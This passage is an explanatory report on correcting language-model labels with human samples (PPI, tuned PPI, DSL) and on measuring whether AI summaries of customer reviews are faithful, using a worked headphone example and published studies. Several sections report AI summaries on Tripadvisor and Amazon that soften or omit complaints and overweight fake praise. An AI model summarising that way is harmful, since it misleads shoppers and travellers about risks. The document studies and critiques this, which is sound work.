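Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the share without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the model's share exceeds the human share in the sample, then subtracts that excess from the model's share in the other reviews:

corrected share = model's share in the other reviews − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

Suppose people code 400 random headphone reviews and find complaints in 20, while the model marks 37 of the same reviews as complaints. The model overcounts by 17 reviews out of 400, or 4.25 percentage points. If the model also marks 9.25% of the other 9,600 reviews, the corrected share is 9.25% − 4.25%, or 5%.

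PPI makes no assumption about the model's errors, so they can be systematic, and they can be worse for some customers than for others. If the model marks nothing, the correction returns the human share.

PPI requires the human-coded reviews to be a random sample of the reviews in question. Suppose the team instead picked 400 easy reviews, on which the model's specificity was 0.99. The measured excess would be only about 0.45 points, and the "corrected" share would still be 8.8%.

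The human labels must also be independent of the model's. The reviewers in the earlier example saw the model's labels and fixed a fifth of its errors, which would have lowered the share only from 9.25% to 8.4%.

Subtracting an excess measured on an old sample can also give the wrong share, because the excess depends on how common the claim is. Suppose the team measured an excess of 4.25 points in January, and by July the true share had doubled from 5% to 10%. The model would report 13.5%, and subtracting January's excess would give 9.25%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 10%, provided the model's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. If they had, both corrections could be wrong.

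### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning (DSL), which works on a similar principle but can use more information. Its steps are as follows:

1. Choose reviews for people to code at random, and record each review's probability of selection.
2. Divide all the reviews into several groups.
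3. For each group, train a program on the human-coded reviews outside it to predict the human label. The program can use the model's label and other details, such as the star rating.
4. Adjust the prediction for each human-coded review, using the formula below. Leave the other predictions unchanged.
5. Average the results, or use them in a statistical analysis.

adjusted value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection

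If 400 of 10,000 reviews are selected at random for human coding, each has a 0.04 probability of selection, so each human-coded review counts 25 times. Suppose the program predicts 0.49 for a review that the model marked as a complaint. If a person agrees that it is a complaint, the adjusted value is 0.49 + 25 × 0.51, or 13.24. If the person disagrees, it is −11.76. These values aren't meaningful for a single review, but their average is an unbiased estimate of the share.

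The key assumption is that the team knows each review's probability of being selected for human coding, and that none of these probabilities is zero. They don't have to be equal, so people can code more of the most informative reviews. The method fails if some reviews had no chance of selection, for example because the team coded only those containing the word "battery". Like the other corrections, it depends on accurate human labels.

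Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 datasets with an older model, Flan-UL2. On a misinformation task, the model was right 78% of the time, but the share calculated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true share 95% of the time, did so in fewer than 1% of trials. With 100 human labels, DSL removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true share 96% of the time.

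Correction did not always make the estimates more accurate. On a task about emotions, the typical error in the shares was 2.9 points without correction and 3.2 with DSL. But the uncorrected confidence intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time, so a researcher would have been far too confident in them.

### What 400 human labels can achieve

A correction can remove the bias from an estimate but still leave it too imprecise to use. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of several methods. The table shows the results of applying them to 10,000 headphone reviews, where people have coded a random 400. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, and 95% of estimates fall within about two standard errors of the truth.

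| Standard error, in percentage points | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.36 | 0.71 |
| Plain PPI | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.85 | 0.60 |

At a specificity of 0.95, plain PPI is no better than using the 400 human labels alone, and the Rogan–Gladen formula is worse. At 0.99, the standard error of plain PPI falls to about 0.6 points, which makes the model's labels very useful.

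Two unlucky samples show why the less specific coder adds so little. In each, the model marks 41 of the 400 reviews instead of the expected 37. The four extra reviews are false alarms in sample 1, while sample 2 contains four more real complaints than expected.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints that people find | 20 | 24 |
| Reviews that the model marks | 41 | 41 |
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | 6.0% |
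| Plain PPI | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Tuned PPI | 4.5% | 5.5% |

Plain PPI lowers the estimate by a full point, on the assumption that the extra marks mean the sample contains too many complaints. This correction is right for sample 2 but wrong for sample 1. About half of this coder's marks are false, so plain PPI adds roughly as much random error as it removes. As a rule of thumb, plain PPI gives a better estimate than the human sample alone only if the model's precision is above about one half.

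### Tuning the correction

Tuned PPI, also called PPI++, adjusts how much the model's labels count:

tuned share = human share in the sample + weight × (model's share in the other reviews − model's share in the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves out the model, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The best weight for the headphone coder is about 0.46, so the tuned estimates in the table fall about halfway between the other two. With a specificity of 0.99, the best weight rises to about 0.79.

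Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, tuned PPI is at least as precise as plain PPI, and that plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the model is perfect. A team has to estimate the weight from its own sample, so the advantage is less certain when that sample is small or contains few complaints. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for Python and R users, covers ways to include uncertainty about the labels in later statistical analysis.

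*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that keeping the probabilities a model gives for each label can be more efficient than reducing them to a single label. With probabilities, a review that has a 55% chance of being a complaint counts for less than one with a 95% chance.

### When machine labels are worth having

The value of the machine labels depends on how strongly they correlate with the human ones. If people have coded a random part of the reviews, the variance (the square of the standard error) of tuned PPI is approximately:

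variance with human labels alone × (1 − correlation² × proportion of reviews without human labels)

The correlation is about 0.64 for the headphone coder and 0.85 for the version with a specificity of 0.99. Tuned PPI with 400 human labels is therefore about as precise as 660 human labels alone in the first case and 1,340 in the second. At 30 seconds a review, coding the extra 260 reviews would take one person about two hours, and coding the extra 940 would take nearly eight.

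Adding machine labels soon stops reducing the standard error. With 400 human labels, the standard error for the headphone coder could not fall below 0.84 points, even with millions of reviews. A better coder or more human labels would help more.

Poor machine labels may add nothing to the human labels used to correct them. Chen and colleagues tried the corrections on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. They used about 40 to 50 human choices per comparison to correct labels from GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, which often disagreed with people. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula, the human choices alone would have given narrower intervals, about 24 to 26 points wide.

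Choosing which reviews people code can make mediocre machine labels much more useful. Suppose people code 200 random reviews that the headphone coder marked as complaints and 200 that it did not. Weighting each group by its true size gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with 0.85 for tuned PPI on a simple random sample. This works because the coder makes most of its mistakes on the marked reviews. However, the 200 unmarked reviews would contain only about one missed complaint, so the estimate of how many complaints the coder misses would be very uncertain. The people who code the reviews should also not know which group each one came from.

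Comparing products requires more labels. With 10,000 reviews and 400 human labels for each of products A and B, tuned PPI would estimate the true 2-point gap with a margin of error of about 3 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,000 human labels per product. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* reports a similar difficulty. After a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each of two groups, the difference could have been anything from −15 to +20 points. An accurate summary of A and B would say that the reviews don't show which battery fails more often.

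### Why corrections did poorly in the LLM hacking study

Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections, including DSL, with 25 to 1,000 human labels. Compared with using uncorrected labels, the corrections led to far fewer false differences but increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that included model labels.

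DSL missed more differences partly because its margins of error account for coding errors. Uncorrected labels produce narrow margins because the calculation leaves those errors out, so Card argues that it is fairer to compare DSL with human labels alone. But DSL also did slightly worse than human labels alone, which Card finds surprising because it uses the same labels plus extra information. Card cites another study, by Yang and colleagues, which found that DSL usually needed 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helped.

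One possible explanation, based on the headphone figures, is that 100 human labels contain too few examples of rare claims. DSL uses those labels to estimate how reliable the model is, and if 5% of texts make a claim, only about five of the 100 will be examples of it. Baumann and colleagues split tasks with as many as 48 categories into yes-or-no questions, so many of their categories were probably rare. For rare claims, a team with only 100 human labels may do better to report the share from the human labels with its wide margin of error, or to give no figure.

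### Whose judgement the correction restores

All three methods correct the model's share towards the human labels, so they reproduce any errors in those labels. In the cryptocurrency study, the model labelled 23.3% of posts as educational. Correcting this share with the final reference labels lowered it to 19.5%. Using one annotator's labels instead lowered it to 12.7%, and using the other's raised it to 24.0%. The choice of annotator therefore changed the result more than the correction with the reference labels did. A confidence interval based on one set of labels would not show this difference, so a team whose coders disagree should report the corrected share under each coder's labels.

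*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a correction that needs no human labels. At least three models, or other imperfect coders, label every text. The method estimates how often each one is wrong from the pattern of agreement among them, then adjusts their labels in much the same way as the Rogan–Gladen formula.

This works only if the coders make their mistakes independently among texts with the same true label and measured features, such as length or difficulty. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts to make independence more plausible, and provide tests that can detect some violations.

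The independence assumption is hard for language models to meet because they can misread a review in the same way. In the extreme case where three models all made the headphone coder's 525 errors, they would agree on every review, and the corrected share would still be 9.25%. Even a small random sample coded by people would probably reveal the problem, because about half of the complaints the models reported would be false.

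## What makes a summary of opinions faithful

Once an agent has the right share for every claim, it still has to put the results into words. A faithful summary of opinions has to meet four requirements:

- Support: at least one review expresses each opinion in the summary.
- Coverage: the important opinions in the reviews appear in the summary.
- Proportion: the wording matches the share of reviews that express each opinion.
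- Polarity: praise remains praise, and complaints remain complaints of about the same strength.

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 headphone reviews praise the sound, 500 say the battery failed within a year, and no other opinion is common. The first summary below meets all four requirements, and each of the others fails only one.

| Fails | Summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Most reviewers praise the sound. About 5% say the battery failed within a year." | None |
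| Support | "Most reviewers praise the sound. About 5% say the battery failed within a year. A few say the headband snapped." | No reviewer mentions a snapped headband. |
| Coverage | "Most reviewers praise the sound." | The battery complaint is missing. |
| Proportion | "Most reviewers praise the sound. About half say the battery failed within a year." | The share is 5%. |
| Polarity | "Most reviewers praise the sound. About 5% say the battery could have held up better in its first year." | A dead battery has become a mild disappointment. |

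The requirements overlap a little. A summary that turned the complaint into praise for the battery would also fail coverage, because the complaint would be missing. Distinguishing them is still useful because a test for one often misses failures of another.

Coverage depends on which opinions count as important, and frequency alone does not determine that. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, points out that a summary of common opinions may leave out rare dangers, such as a product catching fire. A shop could require the summary to include any claim made by at least 5% of reviewers, and any report of injury or fire, however rare. To find such reports, Malon suggests comparing every review with a statement of each risk.

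Hotel reviews are an example of what can happen without such a rule. In July 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? reported that Tripadvisor's AI summaries were masking guests' reports of food poisoning, sexual harassment and poor hygiene. One summary described a hotel's cleanliness as "spotless". According to Which?, at least 412 holidaymakers who say they fell ill after staying there have joined a group legal action. The legal action alone doesn't make the summary unfaithful, because a summary can report only what reviewers wrote. The stronger criticism is that the summaries played down complaints that were in the reviews. Tripadvisor told the travel news site PhocusWire that it "fundamentally disagrees" with this account, and that it suppresses summaries for listings with reports of serious safety incidents.

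### Why one supporting review is not enough

Researchers designed many automatic faithfulness checks for summaries of a single document, such as a news article. These checks often use a model to judge whether the article implies each sentence in the summary. This works for an article, which needs to state a fact only once.

A program that treats 10,000 reviews as one long article will pass the summary "Customers report battery failure" whether one reviewer reports a failure or 5,000 do. Malon found that earlier evaluations of opinion summaries, by both people and programs, counted a summary as fully faithful if even one review supported it.

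The check also becomes easier to pass as the number of reviews grows. Suppose a model wrongly finds support for a claim in one review out of every 1,000. If its errors are independent, the chance that it finds at least one supporting review among 10,000 is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99995

Almost any claim about the headphones would therefore pass, including the claim that the headband snapped, which no reviewer mentioned. Counting the supporting reviews avoids this problem, because ten false matches in 10,000 reviews would be a share of only 0.1%.

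### What "some", "many" and "most" mean

"Most" is the easiest of these words to check, because it means more than half. In everyday English, "some reviewers" can mean as few as two. But readers tend to infer that "some" means fewer than "most", because a writer who knew that most reviewers agreed would normally say so. "Some reviewers praise the sound" is therefore true but misleading when 60% of them do.

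"Many" has no fixed minimum. It can mean a large number, a large share or more than one would expect. If 500 of 10,000 people report that their headphones failed in the first year, that is a large number but a small share, at 5%. It is also more than one would expect if only 1% of similar headphones fail that soon. A reader can't work out the share from the word, and a critic can't easily show that the word is wrong. PhocusWire describes a Google summary for a New York hotel which reports that many reviewers praise the personalised service and some find the service inconsistent, but the split could be 90 to 10 or 55 to 45.

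Leaving the word out doesn't solve the problem, because "customers report" can sound like a description of customers in general.

An agent can at least use the words consistently if its instructions define them, as in this example:

| Share of reviews | Wording |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | "Most reviewers" |
| 20% to 50% | "Many reviewers" |
| 5% to just under 20% | "Some reviewers" |
| Less than 5% | "A few reviewers" |

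These limits are arbitrary, so the summary should also give the figure, as in "some reviewers (about 5%)". The figure matters most when the estimate is near a limit. With 400 human labels, the best estimate of the battery share had a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the true share could count as either "a few" or "some". An agent should write "most" only if the whole confidence interval is above 50%. If the estimate is 52%, give or take 3 points, "about half" is safer.

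A summary must also name the right group of people. "Most customers" is a claim about everyone who bought the headphones, but the agent has read only the reviews.

### Malon's measure of opinion prevalence

Malon's metric replaces the question of whether any review supports a sentence with the question of how many do. It works as follows:

1. Split the summary into sentences.
2. For each sentence, use a model to decide which reviews imply it, and calculate their share of all reviews.
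3. Change the score to zero if the sentence is trivial. A sentence is trivial if it follows from the statement "I bought" plus the name of the product.
4. Change the score to zero if an earlier sentence in the summary already implies this one.
5. Average the scores of all the sentences.

Without the third and fourth steps, a summary could score well by stating the obvious or by repeating the most common opinion, respectively. The table applies the metric to a poor summary of the headphone reviews.

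| Sentence | Reviews that imply it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The sound is good." | 60% | 0.60 |
| "These are headphones." | 100% | 0 (trivial) |
| "They sound good." | 60% | 0 (repeated) |
| "The battery failed within a year." | 5% | 0.05 |

The summary's opinion prevalence is 0.65 / 4, or about 0.16. Without the two penalties it would be 0.56.

Malon tested the metric on 32 Amazon products with eight reviews each. Three people had written a summary for each product. For comparison, Malon made summaries of similar length from randomly chosen review sentences. A "greedy" program made others by repeatedly adding the sentence implied by the most reviews, skipping trivial and repeated sentences.

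| Summaries | Opinion prevalence | Equivalent number of reviews out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.22 to 0.24 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Random sentences | 0.18 to 0.19 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Four programs from 2020 and 2021 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Greedy selection | 0.47 | 3.8 |

Summaries written by people scored only slightly better than randomly selected sentences. One reason is that a sentence copied from a review already has that review's support, so a random summary starts with support from about one in eight reviews. People also tend to combine several points in a sentence, and a review that supports only one of them doesn't count as support. When Malon had a program rewrite the reviews in shorter sentences before they were summarised, two of the four older programs scored within the human range.

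The greedy summaries' lead is probably overstated. The same model chose their sentences and scored them, so any errors it made in choosing also raised the score. On pairs of reviews and summary sentences that people had judged, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was only about 80%. The people who wrote the summaries may also have preferred an informative detail to a common but bland remark such as "It looks good". Even so, the result is a good reason not to grade opinion summaries by their similarity to human ones, which is how many older metrics work. Nobody can keep an accurate count of thousands of opinions, and Malon expects people to do even worse with more reviews.

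However, a summary can have high prevalence without being faithful. A summary containing only "The sound is good" would score 0.60. Adding the battery complaint would lower the score to 0.33, so a summary scores higher by leaving it out. Malon recommends using the metric alongside others and suggests applying it separately to negative opinions. The metric also doesn't check words such as "most". Strictly, no single review implies that "about 5% of reviewers" had a problem, so an evaluator would have to check that figure separately and remove it before scoring the sentence.

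### FactSim and the problem of opposites

Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026), in *FactSim*, propose a metric that does penalise omissions. A language model first turns each opinion in the reviews and the summary into a pair of words, such as "shoes, comfortable". Another model then scores the similarity of the pairs from 0 to 1. The metric combines two averages:

- Coverage takes each pair from the reviews and finds the most similar pair in the summary.
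- Consistency takes each pair from the summary and finds the most similar pair in the reviews.

FactSim is the harmonic mean of the two, like an F1 score. An opinion that appears in many reviews produces many pairs, so leaving it out lowers coverage more. Leaving out a rare complaint has little effect. If the headphone reviews produced 20,000 pairs and 500 of them were about failed batteries, omitting that complaint could lower coverage by at most 0.025.

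Consistency has the same weakness as the single-document check, because one matching review is enough. The pairs also contain no quantities, so "most say the battery died" and "a few say the battery died" would get the same score. Limiting the description to one word also removes the time limit from "failed within a year".

Models that measure similarity often rate opposites as similar, because people use opposite words in similar sentences. When compared with "the car is fast", "the car is quick" scored 0.84 and "the car is slow" scored 0.76. A summary that reversed a complaint could therefore keep most of its similarity score.

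Anghinoni and Sanchez compared FactSim with human ratings of 14 summarisation systems, using 100 sets of eight reviews. FactSim's ranking of the systems agreed fairly well with human ratings of whether the main aspects were present (a rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation was only 0.26 for individual summaries, so FactSim is more useful for choosing a system than for approving a particular summary. They call for test data that includes the number of reviews making each claim, which this dataset lacks.

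Some metrics favour the majority opinion. *OpinioRAG* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2025) compares each generated statement with the most frequent aspect and the predominant sentiment in the retrieved review sentences. If most of the sentences about a product's battery were positive, an accurate statement about early failures would count as an error.

| Test | Support | Coverage | Proportion | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
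| At least one supporting review | Yes | No | No | Reversals only |
| Opinion prevalence | Yes | No | Rewards common opinions but ignores quantity words | Reversals only |
| FactSim | Yes | Yes, by frequency | No | Weak |

Tests that check whether a review implies its summary detect reversed opinions but miss softened ones, because a strong complaint implies a mild one. For example, anyone whose battery died would agree that it "could have held up better".

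### Deciding what to report before writing

Instead of checking proportion and polarity after a model has written the summary, an agent can settle them beforehand. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested this on film critics' reviews. Their system has three steps:

1. A language model records whether each review is positive or negative about seven aspects, such as the plot, the script and the performances.
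2. A program finds the set of verdicts that disagrees as little as possible with all the reviews together.
3. A language model turns each verdict into a sentence and combines the sentences in a paragraph.

The model that writes the text therefore never has to weigh one critic against another. For comparison, Aghaebe and colleagues also gave models all the reviews and asked them to merge the opinions while writing. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on five criteria close to the four requirements, with an extra one for showing disagreement. These are the scores for reporting how common each opinion was:

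| Model that wrote the summary | Merged opinions while writing | Opinions merged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Llama 8B | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3B | 1.3 | 6.6 |

Merging beforehand greatly improved the two Llama models' results, made little difference to the Qwen models' and made GPT-5's slightly worse. The method's main advantage is therefore that the result depends less on the model. The test covered only film reviews.

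The merging step can also discard the numbers that a shopper needs. Suppose 60 of 100 critics praise a film's plot and 40 criticise it. A positive verdict contradicts 40 reviews and a negative one contradicts 60, so a program that picks the verdict with the fewest contradictions reports the majority view and leaves out the size of the minority. Similarly, if 500 of the 2,000 reviewers who mention the headphones' battery report a failure and the other 1,500 are happy with it, the verdict on the battery would be positive.

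For product reviews, it would be better to keep the counts, as Key Point Analysis does. The agent would give the writing model a table of claims, each with its corrected share and permitted wording. A program could then check every figure in the finished paragraph against the table. Only polarity and readability would still depend on the writing model, and people could check a few sentences for softened complaints much faster than they could recount 10,000 reviews.

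### Who judges the judge?

The scores in the last table are only as accurate as GPT-4.1's judgements. Researchers usually test a model's judgements against human ratings, but people make a particular kind of mistake when they rate whole summaries.

A summary is usually defined as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. Suppose a headphone summary has two correct sentences, each scored 1, and one false sentence, scored 0. Its strict score is the minimum, 0. The average is 0.67, and a busy rater may approve the summary because it seems mostly right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether raters do this. They used four sets of summaries in which people had given each summary a single verdict, and had five language models judge each sentence. They then compared the human verdicts with the minimum and the average of the models' sentence scores.

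In two of the sets, for all five models, the human verdicts correlated more strongly with the average. In the other two sets, this was true for three of the five models. Zhang and colleagues also looked for summaries that people had approved but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. For up to 25 of these summaries from each set, an annotator checked the sentences that all five models had flagged.

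| Set of summaries | Approved summaries with a sentence flagged by every model | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Overall, 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful, so people had approved many summaries that contained errors. The correlations are weaker evidence because one false alarm changes the minimum more than the average, so mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the models misjudged between 10% and 29% of sentences, and showed mathematically that errors at these rates would not explain the pattern. But the estimates came from only 25 summaries in each set, and most of the texts were not reviews.

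People who judge a summary as a whole may overlook isolated errors, so they should be asked about each sentence separately. Otherwise, a metric that also overlooks these errors may agree with the human verdicts better than a strict metric does. The Wayfair evaluation, which found no error in 84% of summaries, may have been less affected by this bias because its evaluators were looking for specific kinds of error.

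*Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025), which tested language models as judges of conversation summaries, suggests that they also tend to overestimate faithfulness. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), people wrote their own opinion on a public question and then rated a summary of other people's opinions. The correlation between their ratings and those of general-purpose models never exceeded 0.4. But only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so the study can't show how closely two people would have agreed.

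Proportion is especially hard for a model to judge. To check a figure such as "about 5%", the model would have to read and count all the reviews in one attempt, a task that models did badly in the tests of long documents. Coding each review separately and then counting the results gives better evidence.

A team can test a judge with summaries that fail in known ways, like those in the table of headphone summaries. For each of 50 products, the team would write a faithful summary and four altered versions that each break one requirement, then record how often the judge detects each kind of failure. The team should report the four results separately, because a judge could find nearly every invented claim but miss most of the softened complaints.

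### Are hotel summaries too positive?

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 guest reviews from the previous year. They measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) based on the words it contains. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, a gap of 0.23. The gap was larger for hotels with few reviews and for low-rated hotels, where it reached about 0.45. It was greatest at around 2.5 to 3 stars and shrank towards zero at 5 stars. Quan and Shen conclude that the summaries make bad hotels look more like good ones, and suggest that this could count as deception under US consumer law.

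The direction of this result is plausible, but VADER may exaggerate its size. The program adds up the scores of the positive and negative words in a text, then converts the total x to a final score:

final score = x / √(x² + 15)

The word "good" counts as 1.9, so a text with one "good" and no other emotional words scores 0.44. Suppose six of seven guests write glowing reviews that each score 0.95, and the seventh writes an angry one that scores −0.70. The average is 0.71. A summary in the same proportions might have six positive words as strong as "good" and one equally strong negative word. These add up to 9.5, which gives a score of 0.93. If Quan and Shen scored each text as a whole, a perfectly proportionate summary could produce almost the entire gap. The effect would also be largest for hotels with mixed reviews and disappear for those that everyone praises, much like the pattern they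 found.

Holtz (2026) discussed the study at the same conference in *Generative AI as a market intermediary* and also asked whether the result would hold with other measures of sentiment. Holtz, a business school researcher who also works part-time for OpenAI, thinks one website and one summariser are too little evidence to conclude that AI always amplifies praise. A more direct test would code specific complaints in the reviews and check whether the summaries accurately convey how common and how strong those complaints were.

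### Fake reviews on Amazon

A summary can also be too positive because it gives some reviews more weight than others. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that this happens on Amazon. By their account, Amazon's system finds keywords that many reviews share and bases the summary on the reviews that mention them. People paid to write fake reviews tend to praise the same general merits, so their reviews are more likely to match the keywords.

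Zhai and Ching first examined older reviews that earlier research had linked to sellers who bought fake reviews. The suspected fakes averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for other reviews, and resembled one another more. When they grouped the reviews by theme, 50% of the suspected fakes belonged to a common theme, compared with 42% of the others. At these rates, if 20% of a product's reviews were fake, fakes would make up only about 23% of the reviews behind its summary.

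They then collected the summaries of 16,921 products in September 2025. Since they couldn't identify the fake reviews directly, they compared products that Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, with those of other sellers. They also used credibility grades from the website RateBud. Among products with similar ratings on the same page of search results, summaries were about 0.1 stars more positive on a five-star scale for products with poor grades, and about 0.07 stars less positive for products that Amazon sells.

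Products that Amazon sells may differ from others in many ways besides fake reviews. Zhai and Ching addressed this by looking at products priced above $100, for which fake reviews are expensive because sellers usually refund the product's price to the people who write them. Among these products, the difference between Amazon's and other sellers' disappeared. This supports their explanation, although expensive products may also attract more careful reviewers. The RateBud comparison is less convincing because the grades partly depend on the text of the reviews, so a product could get a poor grade just because its reviews all sound alike.

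After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of the products with poor grades improved by about 20% relative to other products. The timing fits the theory, but the study can't rule out other changes that helped the same sellers.

### Minority opinions in public deliberations

Summaries can also leave out genuine opinions in favour of common themes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested this with 3,000 opinions on ten public questions. The researchers also collected 4,500 human ratings of summaries and used most of them to train a small model as a judge. They then had 18 language models summarise the opinions.

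To study minority opinions, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They identified the minority opinions by asking people whether their view differed from that of most Americans, and by using a program to find opinions with unusual content. The judge rated, from 0 to 1, how well the summaries represented each opinion.

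| Gap between majority and minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves a minority | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions that the program found unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. The two methods also picked mostly different people. One person who felt in the minority was unsure about tariffs, as many others were, while someone with the unusual view that tariffs help restart conversations about race did not feel in the minority.

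The gaps are small, and the judge may account for part of them. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, better than any general-purpose model but far from perfect. It may give lower scores to hesitant or unusual opinions even when the summary includes them. A gap also isn't necessarily unfair. A short summary of 1,000 opinions can't include every view, and a proportionate one should give a view held by 5% of people less space than one held by 60%. To show unfairness, an audit would have to compare the space or wording each view receives with the share of people who hold it.

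### Should a summary mirror the reviews or correct them?

Some of these disputes come from different ideas of what a summary is for. If the purpose is to mirror the reviews, a faithful summary accurately reports what people wrote, including in fake reviews. A summary meant to help people judge the product ought to correct for fake reviews and for the fact that reviewers are not typical customers.

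Removing fake reviews can change the wording of a summary. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 headphone reviews praise the sound, but 2,500 of those 6,000 are fake. Without the fakes, 3,500 of 7,500 reviews praise the sound, or 47%, so "most reviewers" becomes "many". The share that complain about the battery rises from 5% to 6.7%.

Zhai and Ching favour correction. They argue that making current systems more accurate would only worsen the bias, because a more accurate system would pick up more of the exaggerated praise in fake reviews. But fake reviews cause two separate problems. One is that they get more weight than other reviews, a failure of proportion that an agent can fix by counting every review once for each claim it makes. The other is that they are counted at all, which better counting can't fix because somebody has to decide which reviews are fake.

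That decision is the main reason to object to correction. A shop that earns money from sales could remove genuine complaints as suspicious without readers of the summary knowing. A summary that mirrors the reviews is easier to check because anyone who has them can repeat the count.

Companies already do some of both. Google told PhocusWire that it removes reviews it detects as fake and doesn't use them in summaries. Booking.com accepts reviews only from people who booked and completed a stay, and summarises only properties with at least 15 written reviews from the past three years. GetYourGuide, which sells tours, always includes the most common criticism alongside the praise. This ensures that criticism is covered, but it could give a complaint from 1% of customers as much prominence as praise from 90%, unless the wording shows the difference. The hotel data company Lighthouse shows couples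 a summary of reviews by other couples, which may be more useful to them but reflects only that group's opinions.

It is harder to correct for the customers who never wrote a review. If people with dead batteries are more likely to write one, the failure rate among all buyers is below 5%, but the reviews don't show by how much. The shop would need other evidence, such as warranty claims.

The best compromise is for the shop to publish its rules for excluding reviews, then summarise the rest without changing their balance of opinion. It would also state how many reviews it removed and keep the original count available. In the example, the summary could report that 6.7% of the 7,500 reviews that passed the shop's checks describe a battery failure within a year, compared with 5% of all 10,000. If the shop also has warranty figures, it should report them separately, so that readers can distinguish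 what reviewers wrote from what the shop knows.

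## How distorted summaries change decisions

An error in a summary changes a decision only if it moves the reported figure past the point where the reader would choose differently. Suppose a shopper won't buy headphones if more than 8% of reviewers say the battery failed within a year. If the true share is 5% but the summary reports the headphone coder's 9.25%, the shopper rejects a pair they would otherwise have bought. A summary that reports 6% is also wrong, but it doesn't change the shopper's decision to buy.

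### Who an error misleads, and what it costs

The coder's errors give the shopper a stricter limit than the one they chose. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the reported share passes 8% as soon as the true share passes 3.5%:

(0.08 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.035

The shopper therefore rejects every model with a true share between 3.5% and 8%, although they meant to accept them all. They never accept a model they meant to reject, because this coder overstates every share below one third. The coder understates majorities, however. If 52% of responses to a consultation oppose a plan, it reports 49.2%. Officials who had promised to drop the plan if a majority opposed it would then keep it.

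Shoppers have different limits, and an error misleads only those whose limit lies between the true share and the reported one. If limits were spread evenly from 0% to 20%, reporting 9.25% instead of 5% would mislead about 21% of shoppers, and reporting 6% would mislead 5%.

The cost of a wrong decision depends on how far the true share is from the shopper's limit. Suppose the headphones cost $92 and are worth $100 to the shopper if the battery lasts, but nothing if it fails. Treating the share of complaints as the chance of failure, the expected gain from buying is:

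$8 − $100 × chance of failure

The shopper's limit is 8% because the gain is zero there. At a true share of 5%, wrongly rejecting the headphones costs the shopper $3 on average, but at 7.5% it costs only 50 cents. Small errors can reverse a decision only when the choice is close, so the mistake costs each shopper little, though it may happen thousands of times on a popular product page.

### Having a summary and having a wrong one

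Even an accurate summary can change what people buy, because it is quicker to read than the reviews. To measure the harm from distortion, an experiment needs a group that reads only the reviews, a group that reads an accurate summary and a group that reads a distorted one. Suppose 50% of the first group buy the product, 58% of the second and 70% of the third. Having a summary then accounts for 8 percentage points, and the distortion for another 12. Without the group that reads an accurate summary, researchers would see a difference of 20 points and couldn't tell how much of it came from the distortion.

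### The San Diego experiment

The best-known experiment lacked that middle group. In a University of California San Diego study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) reported that people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. They measured how often summaries change the tone of a text and tested whether such changes affect choices.

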